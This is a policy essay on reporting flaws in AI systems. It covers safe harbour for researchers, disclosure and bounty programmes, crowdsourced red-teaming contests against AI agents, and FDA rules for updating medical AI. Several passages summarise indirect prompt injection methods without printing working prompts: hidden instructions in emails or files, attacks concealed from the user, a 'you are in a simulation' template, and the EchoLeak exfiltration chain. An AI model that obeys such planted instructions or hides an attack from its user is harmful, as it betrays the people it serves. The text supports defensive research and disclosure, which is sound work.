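A security company can probably afford a lawyer to read a vendor's terms before it tests anything, but a graduate student usually can't. Testing an AI model for harmful output often breaks the terms of use, even if the student reports every result. In the policy memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal flaws.

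That March, the same group of researchers had proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which asks companies for two voluntary promises. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow established disclosure practice, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts for that testing. The second matters because a company can ban a researcher at no expense, and a ban ends the research immediately.

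The paper's most important condition is that a company shouldn't leave the decision about who acted in good faith to "the sole discretion" of its own staff, which the paper says Meta and Anthropic did at the time. A promise not to sue gives researchers little protection if the company can withdraw it after reading an embarrassing report.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

A year later, 34 authors, including people from Microsoft, Google and the bug bounty companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd, proposed a way to handle the reports. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise their paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that researchers often keep a flaw to themselves or tell only one of the developers it affects, while others post it online. "Right now it's a little bit of the Wild West," Longpre said in *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous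 AI Flaws*, an article carried by MIT Media Lab.

Their standard report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the reporter should also state how often they occur. This is the main addition to an ordinary software report, and it makes a later fix much easier to judge than a single screenshot would. Suppose a researcher reports that an injection works in 30% of attempts, and after an update it fails 20 times in a row. The update has almost certainly helped, because 20 straight failures would otherwise have less than a one in a thousand chance of happening. The true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

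Companies would also run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Each programme would publish rules of engagement, legally protect anyone who follows them, and let people report a flaw anonymously and still discuss it with the engineers. Many firms offer only a company email address, which doesn't provide this.

The third proposal was a coordination centre for flaws that several vendors share. It would pass each report to the affected model developers, application makers, hosting services and government agencies. It would also decide how long a sensitive flaw should stay private and consider requests for more time.

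Aim Labs took the obvious step of reporting EchoLeak to Microsoft, but a team building a similar assistant elsewhere might have learned of the technique only when attackers did. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who finds a problem in one system isn't looking across every vendor for the same structural weakness.

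### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Safe harbour has made the most progress, at least in written commitments. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies can attach to their programmes. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if somebody else does (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). US prosecutors said in 2022 that they wouldn't charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer thinks that policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

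In its older safe harbour for ordinary security research, HackerOne tells the two sides to settle disputes over good faith by looking to common research practice, which is close to what the 2024 paper proposed. Anthropic's terms were less generous. In the disclosure policy it used until May 2026, Anthropic promised not to sue researchers who "in our sole determination" had made a good-faith effort (Anthropic, 2026). HackerOne's listing showed the programme as covered by the older safe harbour but left the field for the AI version blank. The policy also excluded adversarial testing of models, although it gave a separate address for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since moved the programme to a bug bounty.

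*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) compared the options for reporting a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, so both authors know the reporting channels from experience and have a stake in changing them.

| Company | Route for a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for biological, chemical and similar risks | By application; covered by a non-disclosure agreement |
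| Anthropic | Bounty for the same kinds of risk | By application; covered by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No agreement to sign and no payment; publication once both sides agree the timing |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to explain the method or follow the report |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | An automated reply was the only response to one serious report |

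The non-disclosure agreements can still apply after a flaw is fixed. Anthropic's bars participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without consent, though they may disclose that the programme exists and that they took part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether a participant may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's newer cyber programme explicitly allows this. The company set up that programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, so outside pressure may explain the openness more than the nature of the risk does.

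Smaller companies tend to do less. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. On the same subject, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) describes a first wave of companies beginning to adapt.

### Routing flaws that several vendors share

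Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLARE-AI* a system they built that is something like the part of the proposed coordination centre that would receive reports. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

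FLARE-AI is an open-source form with up to 30 questions, six of them required. The first questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, it produces a report that other organisations' software can read and suggests who should receive it. Notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

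The tool was still a demonstration when it came out on 1 July 2026, and it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its designers tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated software fixes between researchers and vendors since 1988. The institute's AI Security Incident Response Team began work in 2023 with a focus on systems used in defence and national security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the team handles ordinary software flaws, weaknesses in machine learning, and attacks that combine the two. Staff from both teams review FLARE-AI reports and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure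 with all affected vendors. They can also issue CVE numbers.

The institute is the nearest thing to the centre proposed in 2025. It has long experience of persuading rival companies to fix the same flaw on the same timetable, but it depends on AI developers choosing to cooperate. A US executive order of June 2026 requires a separate government clearinghouse. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, complains that the order explains how to benchmark the flaws that machines find but not how those flaws will reach the people who must fix them.

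### Publication and the attackers who read it

When an ordinary software flaw is published, attackers can use it against customers who haven't installed the patch. Publishing EchoLeak didn't create that risk for Copilot, because Microsoft had already updated it for every customer. The danger was to other products with a similar weakness, whose makers may have had no warning. That is a good reason to warn those makers before publication, but it hardly justifies never publishing, since a company can't defend its product against a technique it hasn't heard of.

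Some jailbreaks are more dangerous, because a working prompt that gets a model to explain a chemical weapon could harm people even after one vendor has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Those descriptions would tell customers and officials most of what they need to know. Complete secrecy is also hard to maintain, because researchers who get no answer sometimes publish everything in frustration.

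Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of reports on unfixed flaws would attract thieves. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no reports by default and lets the reporter decide who receives them. This mostly shifts the risk to the recipients, because a report sent to twelve organisations can leak from any of them. For the worst flaws, it would be safer to send the details only to developers whose models are known to be affected, and a warning without details to everyone else.

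### Reports that are not security flaws

A company's security team can't do much about a chatbot that invents a court case. Stanford HAI gives racial bias in medical imaging as another example of an AI flaw that differs from a security gap, and says that such flaws are often discovered only once millions of people are using a model. If a company invites reports about all these flaws, it will get many that its security staff can't act on, and some that are wrong.

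Longpre and colleagues reply that a form can sort reports by type, so that each goes to people who can deal with it. They also admit that people will disagree about what counts as a flaw, because that depends on judgements about acceptable behaviour. Neither point justifies having no channel. A thumbs-down button records that an answer was bad, but it doesn't let the user explain how to produce many more like it.

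Security flaws and bad model behaviour are also harder to separate than many policies imply. EchoLeak depended on the model following instructions in the wrong text. A vendor might well have rejected a report of that behaviour alone as a model issue. It became a data theft that Microsoft rated critical only when combined with the rest of the chain. Companies that accept only complete attacks will learn about the components late.

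### A deadline for a flaw that needs retraining

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides, since it simply patched one flaw in its classifiers but had to restructure its safeguards to deal with another.

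A slow fix is still a poor reason to refuse the report. The developer can narrow the system's permissions, filter the inputs, switch off a feature or tell customers what to avoid long before a new model is ready. If it allows publication only after a complete repair, the report may never be published, since OpenAI itself doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection.

Retraining doesn't always take longer than other repairs. OpenAI may have retrained its Atlas agent in only about two months. Microsoft took three to five months to fix EchoLeak and four to six to fix the earlier Copilot leak, though neither flaw was publicly described as a retraining problem.

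Software researchers have traditionally given vendors a few months' notice before publishing. Ninety days would be a sensible default for a flaw that needs retraining, provided the deadline is for a public warning rather than a perfect fix. Within the first week or so, the developer should confirm the report and limit what a successful attack can reach. By day 90, it should disclose the kind of flaw, the affected products, any fix so far and the precautions customers can take. The working attack could stay private for another 90 days if the developer is preparing a retrained model and can show that its temporary protections work. A coordinator such as CERT should decide whether to grant the extension, because the developer and the finder both have an interest in the decision.

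Once it has retrained the model, the developer should publish the success rates of fresh attacks before and after retraining. If the rate has fallen from 60% to 10%, customers can decide whether 10% is acceptable for their uses, and further secrecy would mostly protect the developer's reputation. The deadline should be moved up if attackers are already using the flaw. Recipients can't tell whether a flaw is already public unless they ask, and of the forms Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only CERT's and Google's included that question.

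When several vendors share a flaw, they all need the same start date, or the first to announce it will expose the others' customers. No deadline works well for models people have downloaded, because the developer can't update those copies. Their users depend on the public warning, so it should include a protection they can add themselves.

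## Crowds of testers, from a military medical pilot to paid bounties

Aim Labs studied Copilot without being asked. The owner of a less famous system could wait years for a volunteer that good, so some organisations recruit large numbers of testers. The US military has recruited clinicians, and AI companies use contests and bounties, which are payments for reporting a flaw.

### Clinicians against three language models

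In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) completed a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts took part, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, which compared three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot.

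The pilot tested models that the military might one day use in both roles, so there was no fielded version to repair. The same method would work on a fielded system, but the organisers would need a way to deal quickly with anything dangerous the volunteers found.

The volunteers invented patients and asked the models to summarise their records or advise on their care. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* reports that the organisers masked the models' identities to prevent bias, and that a Pentagon spokesperson wouldn't name the models afterwards. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a model it already uses was one of the three tested.

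The exercise produced more than 800 findings, or about four per participant. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by OrangeSlices AI as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, describes them as findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases" but doesn't define a finding. They may range from well-documented failures to single answers that a clinician disliked. The announcement also doesn't say how many conversations the volunteers had, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The only example the spokesperson gave was bias related to demographics.

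Clinicians are still a good choice for this work. A summary can read well but leave out the one drug that makes the next prescription dangerous. A security specialist would probably approve that summary, and an automated attacker would miss the omission unless someone had already defined it as a failure. Clinicians also know which questions their colleagues are likely to ask in a hurry.

Bias is harder for an individual volunteer to establish, because a model that gives poor advice about a female patient may give equally poor advice about a male one. The tester has to submit the same case twice, changing only the patient's sex, and repeat this often enough to rule out chance. Such pairs are easy to write when the patients are invented, so the organisers of a future exercise could ask every volunteer for a few.

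The Pentagon planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and to use them in its policies on generative AI. CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. These are sensible uses for a test before purchase, but the announcement doesn't say whether the makers of the three models received the findings or who had to respond to them.

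The Military Health System had other AI to test. Its January 2024 inventory listed over 120 active projects, including tools that read radiology images and models that make predictions about mental health. According to the Military Health System, the Defense Health Agency released a tool that records and analyses conversations to a limited extent in late 2025. That tool would be an obvious candidate for the pilot's benchmarks or for testing by another crowd of clinicians.

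### Two public contests on simulated agents

The medical volunteers worked without prize money, although CDAO had offered it in an earlier exercise. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes that exercise as a bounty for finding unknown risks in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots. The security firm Gray Swan has offered prizes on a much larger scale. Its contest with the UK's AISI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results.

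Participants attacked AI agents in simulated workplaces. One agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to make it reveal someone else's records. Another sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and the attacker had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. The models were real, and some had not yet been released, but the tools and records were simulated. The contest shows how models behave in roles like these, but it is weaker evidence about any particular product, which would have its own filters and permissions.

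*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor in which attackers could only place text in something the agent read, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios they also had to conceal the attack, so that the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

| | 2025 contest | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
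| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Every model in both contests failed some of the time. In 2025 attackers eventually got every model to break its rules in every category the organisers had specified. In 2026 attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

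In 2025, hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An owner who has tested an assistant only with direct attacks has therefore probably missed the more serious weakness.

### How far attacks carry over

A crowd that attacks many models at once can show whether a flaw belongs to one product or to most of them. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou estimates that 15–50% of attacks carry over from one model to another. Zou is a researcher at Gray Swan, so this is the organiser's own estimate. Attackers could reuse one template from the 2025 contest by changing only the harmful request. It worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

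Dziemian and colleagues measured this more carefully by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, carried over best, working 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus, though they worked 25–64% of the time on other weak models.

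A flaw reported in a stronger competitor is therefore a reason for the owner of a fielded system to test at once, while a flaw in a weaker one is less urgent. A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily safer, since both contests showed only a weak link between general ability and resistance to attack.

Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model on which they had originally worked. A developer who receives one screenshot of a successful attack, tries the attack once and sees it fail may therefore wrongly conclude that the report was false.

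A large crowd is useful partly because it is more likely to include a few exceptional people. In the 2026 contest, one person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation, and these worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Three of the next four most widespread templates also came from one person each. An organisation that can't attract hundreds of testers might do nearly as well by hiring two winners of these contests, at least for prompt injection. It couldn't replace 200 clinicians that way, because their value lies in knowing different parts of medicine.

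### What the bounties pay for

A contest ends after a few weeks, but a bounty can stay open as long as people use the product. The Pentagon's bounties had fixed dates from 2016 until December 2023, when CDAO announced a continuous one for its own systems. AI companies now run both kinds.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Highest reward | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Jailbreaks |
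| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty | One prompt that gets answers to five biological safety questions | $25,000 | Everything else |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threat information | $35,000 | Ordinary software flaws, which have their own programme |
| Google, AI bounty | Attacks that steal or alter a user's data, and some other abuses | $30,000 with bonuses | Jailbreaks |

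OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty to the public in March 2026 for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. A prompt injection qualifies only if it hijacks the victim's agent at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check but measures danger poorly. An attack that works one time in ten and reaches the agents of 1,000 people will succeed against about 100 of them. The chain of flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent worked about half the time, so it would only just have met the threshold.

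OpenAI's $7,500 reward is for serious, consistently reproducible problems reported with recommended fixes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks in separate private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes one that accepted applications for two months and offered the full reward to the first person whose prompt worked on all five questions without triggering moderation.

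Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports all year. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the current safeguards, along with the harmful questions they must get it to answer. This suits the interval between formal tests because participants attack what customers are using now. The top reward is more than double the $15,000 that Anthropic offered in 2024 for breaking safeguards it hadn't yet released.

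Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement also covers the questions, the details of the safeguards and the names of other participants. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because a list of what a company most fears would help people who want to do harm. But jailbreaks also stay secret after they are fixed, so outsiders learn how well the safeguards are working only when the company chooses to publish. Anthropic alone decides whether an answer is detailed enough to earn a bounty.

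Google started its current AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports a basic reward of up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for the same attack in a standard one. The flagships include Search, Gemini and Workspace, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, and bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise the total to $30,000.

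In its first year of paying for AI flaws, Google received over 150 reports and paid $55,000 in rewards (Google, 2025). About one report in six, or roughly 25, led to "key improvements", though Google's staff also had to read the rest. Google's payments for AI flaws rose to $890,000 in 2025, according to heise, in *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. A live event in Tokyo produced 70 valid reports and $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report.

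These rewards influence which flaws testers look for. A clinician who found that a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of patients would struggle to get paid by any of the four programmes. OpenAI does, however, consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Hospitals and other customers can't rely on the developers' bounties to find the failures specific to their own work.

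### Duplicates and missing rates

CAISI helped with the 2026 contest, and NIST calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. The contests are good for comparing models. In 2026, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each and appeared under randomised names, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the attack success rate. The 2025 comparison was a little less fair because OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants had already learned what worked.

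The success rates are much less informative about risk in ordinary use. Attackers in the 2026 contest could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

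A contest's success rate depends on how the organisers count. The 2025 totals imply that about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper's overall average, in a breakdown by type of attack and violation, is 12.7%. The same participant may also submit a successful text many times with small changes. In 2026 the organisers removed exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, which differ if even one letter is changed. They left near-copies in because they saw no right way to remove them.

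Duplicates can also help testers estimate roughly how many flaws remain. Suppose two groups test a system separately. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second group therefore found 30% of the first group's flaws. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the system has about 100. The two groups have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain.

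This method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Both groups tend to find the easy ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, though it is still better than no estimate. Bounty rules usually cause the overlap data to be lost, because researchers have little reason to report a flaw that others have already reported. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, Google paid nothing for issues it already knew about.

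To estimate how often its note summariser goes wrong on an ordinary day, a hospital needs a random sample of ordinary use, which neither attacks nor duplicates provide. If 200 clinicians each checked 20 randomly chosen summaries, they would cover 4,000. An error rate of 1% in that sample would be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, provided the clinicians graded reliably. The attack exercise would still be worth running, because a rare, fatal failure may not appear in 4,000 summaries.

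Reporting testers' effort also helps readers judge how much a crowd's success or failure means. Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours over two months on an earlier bounty for a prototype of its safeguards. Neither the Pentagon's 800 findings nor Google's 150 reports came with a comparable figure.

### The cost of sorting reports

Contest organisers can sort thousands of attacks with little effort because they define success beforehand. In the 2026 contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model then scored the visible reply, usually for how well it concealed the attack. The 2025 organisers also used automated judges, with human experts from the government institutes available for appeals. Bounty reports are harder to sort because anyone can submit any claim, and an engineer may need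 hours to find that one is false.

Language models have made false reports of flaws much easier to produce. The small team that maintains curl, a free data-transfer program used on a huge number of devices, received so many plausible machine-written reports of nonexistent flaws that it eventually stopped paying for reports. A large company can hire more people to sort through them, but volunteers have to use time they would have spent fixing real flaws.

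Suppose each report takes two hours to check and one in 20 is real. The team then spends 40 hours for each real flaw it confirms. If machine-written reports double the volume without adding any real flaws, the team spends 80 hours on each one, and the real reports wait longer in the queue. The delay harms users of a fielded system most, because an attacker can find the same flaw in the meantime.

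Google has cut the standard rewards for its Chrome browser because AI tools make it easier to write detailed reports of little value, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). It now wants short reports with a working demonstration, and gives extra consideration to those that suggest a fix. Google still expects its total payments to rise in 2026, so the change mostly shifts money towards flaws that AI has trouble finding.

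Asking testers to demonstrate a flaw seems better than banning machine-written reports, since a model can also find real flaws. But it shuts out people who notice a problem and can't reproduce it. A nurse might see a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose without knowing how to write a test that reproduces the error. A hospital should have a separate, simpler route for its own staff, and have a technical tester reproduce the problems they report.

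### What the crowd gets to decide

Crowdsourced testing can also leave the public with very little influence. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that in most exercises, an organiser gathers critical thinkers, gives them access to a system, asks them to make it misbehave, and analyses the results. Participants usually test a system that has already been built, and have no say in whether it should be built or used.

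The medical pilot was better in this respect because the military hadn't yet committed to either use. Clinicians could in principle have shown that an advisory chatbot was a bad idea, but this would have mattered only if the organisers had asked them whether to use one. A count of vulnerabilities in each model doesn't answer that question.

Singh and colleagues also argue that prompting a model is too narrow a test. Military and computer security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, including the routine habits that cause accidents. In a hospital, such a team might ask whether doctors still read the original notes once a summary is available, and whom they would tell if the summary was wrong. A crowd of clinicians could answer both questions without knowing how to attack AI.

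People who take part in public events also learn how these systems fail. A doctor who has spent an afternoon getting a chatbot to invent a diagnosis will probably check its next one. Participants benefit in this way even if the organiser ignores the results, but repairs depend on how the organiser uses them.

Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and AISI and CAISI the full set. It published only 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. This arrangement limits the risk of misuse and gets the evidence to people who can act on it, but each developer still decides what to fix. Gray Swan hopes to publish new results every quarter, which would at least show whether the same developers keep failing in the same way.

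## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

An AI company that learns of a flaw from a contest or a bounty can release a fix as soon as it is ready, but the maker of a medical device often can't. In the United States, the maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a version with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a diagnostic model will usually count as such a change. If every retraining needs its own review, doctors keep using a version with a known weakness until the review is finished.

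Fibresolve, a program that looks for a lung disease in CT scans, shows how long FDA review can take. The agency received the first application from the manufacturer, Imvaria, in June 2022 and authorised the device in January 2024 (FDA, 2024). A second application took 130 days, from 30 June to 7 November 2025, according to FDA's public record, although it mainly asked for permission to make later changes. If a red team found a flaw and engineers retrained the model in six weeks, a 130-day review would make the period of exposure about four times as long.

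The permission Imvaria wanted is called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its future updates and how it will test them, and FDA approves the plan along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

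The description of modifications must list each specific change the maker expects to make and how the device should perform afterwards. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a related FDA draft, which covers all kinds of devices and says a plan should include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A maker therefore can't ask for advance approval to fix whatever problems are found later.

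The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance tests and the release of the update. It also fixes the pass marks in advance, so that engineers who have spent months on a new model cannot choose the standard after seeing the result. Under the guidance, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

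In the impact assessment, the device maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will control the risks. For example, new training data might make a model better on scans from one manufacturer's machines but worse on scans from another's. The device maker should identify that risk and say which test would reveal it.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change the plan describes without asking FDA again, provided it follows the protocol. It must document the change, and FDA recommends telling users what changed and how the device now performs. If the new model misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. Significant departures from a plan generally need a new application, and a company that skips this step risks having its product seized.

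### What Fibresolve may change

The Fibresolve program labels a scan either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". IPF, or idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a scarring of the lungs that doctors struggle to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases, sometimes even with a biopsy. Specialists are supposed to weigh the label against everything else they know about the patient.

FDA (2025) cleared the plan for three kinds of change, listed in the first three rows of the table. The other rows show how FDA's general rules would apply to changes that Imvaria might want to make.

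| Change to Fibresolve | Likely route |
|---|---|
| New model architecture | Plan |
| New training data | Plan |
| Extra inputs used alongside the scan | Plan |
| Chest X-rays in place of CT scans | New application |
| Diagnosis of a different lung disease | New application |
| A looser accuracy standard for updates | New application, because it alters the plan itself |
| A security patch that leaves the diagnosis unchanged | Probably no application, but the maker must document it |

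Imvaria has already used the plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe a second version of Fibresolve. Their co-authors include the company's chief executive. The new version adds a model that considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan, and combines it with the original model. If any of that information is missing, the original model works alone. (The paper dates the plan to the first authorisation, but FDA's summary describes it as an addition made in 2025.)

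The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF. The old version found 34 of the 83 and the new one found 37. Among the other 217 patients, false alarms fell from 29 to 26. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and the new one was right for eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance.

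The plan required Imvaria to show only that sensitivity, the share of IPF patients the program finds, hadn't fallen by 10 percentage points or more. The same margin applied to specificity, the share of other patients the program correctly leaves unflagged. That margin is generous for a program whose original sensitivity was 41%. Successive updates could each lower performance a little, although the protocol limits this by also holding every new version to the overall standards for the original device.

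### Security duties under section 524B

A separate security law, Section 524B (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code), took effect in March 2023. It applies to companies seeking permission to sell a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Fibresolve receives scans through an online service, so the law presumably applied to Imvaria's 2025 application.

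The company must give FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale "in a reasonable time". The plan has to include coordinated disclosure, so a researcher who finds a flaw should at least have somewhere to report it, which many AI vendors do not offer.

The law also requires the maker to release patches for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, on a regular cycle that it can justify. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, the maker must release a patch as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. The law doesn't specify a number of days for either.

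Makers must also supply a list of the software components in the device. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source library, the maker can use the list to check quickly which of its products contain that library. The list is much less useful against attacks on the model, because it won't show that somebody poisoned the training data.

Section 524B doesn't require adversarial testing of a device after it is sold, although it would allow FDA to require such testing by regulation. FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity recommends security testing after release, including penetration testing, but companies may meet the law in other ways. For now, a maker could probably comply by watching for reported flaws in its software components, without having anyone attack its model. That would leave a large gap, since few outsiders can examine the model and they are unlikely to publish flaws in it.

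### Whether a red team's fix would fit the plan

If testers find that a subtle alteration to a scan makes Fibresolve return "Inconclusive" for a patient who clearly has IPF, the obvious fix is to retrain the model on altered scans. FDA lists "robustness" among the reasons for adding training data, so this fix could well fall within the plan. The public summary doesn't specify whether deliberately altered scans are acceptable training data, and Imvaria would be wise to ask before relying on this fix.

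A bigger problem is that the tests described in the summary measure accuracy on ordinary patients, and none of them repeats the attack. The retrained model could pass them all and still be vulnerable to it. Imvaria would have to add a retest of the attack, as with any security fix, but the plan doesn't appear to require one.

Other fixes would fit less well. A filter that rejects suspicious scans, for example, isn't a new architecture, new training data or an extra input to the model. The company would have to judge whether the filter could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as it might if it turned away scans from real patients. If so, the filter would need a new application.

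Section 524B requires an urgent patch for a critical vulnerability, but it contains no exemption from the need to get FDA's permission for significant changes. A company whose retrained model falls outside its plan could therefore be legally required to release the patch urgently and also to wait for FDA's permission.

Makers could avoid much of this by planning for attacks. A plan could list retraining on adversarial examples as an expected change, and the protocol could set a minimum resistance to new attacks alongside the minimum accuracy. This seems specific enough for FDA, and it resembles electronic warfare reprogramming, in which forces agree on the procedure before they know which radar will change. Such a plan wouldn't cover the kinds of flaws nobody foresaw, which red teams are best at finding.

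The maker can still protect patients from an unforeseen flaw while it waits for a review, by warning hospitals or returning to an authorised version without the flaw. If someone found a way to mislead the second version of Fibresolve with false lung-capacity figures, for example, Imvaria could probably run the original model alone, because that is already the fallback.

### The European version

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. It classes medical AI as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. If the system keeps learning in use, a change doesn't count as substantial when the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also explain how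 the system will continue to comply.

Fibresolve doesn't keep learning in use, since Imvaria retrains it and releases numbered versions. Such a device could probably still benefit, because the Act defines a substantial modification as a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. FDA's guidance is clearer, expressly covering both automatic updates and those people carry out. It is also more detailed about the protocol and its pass marks.

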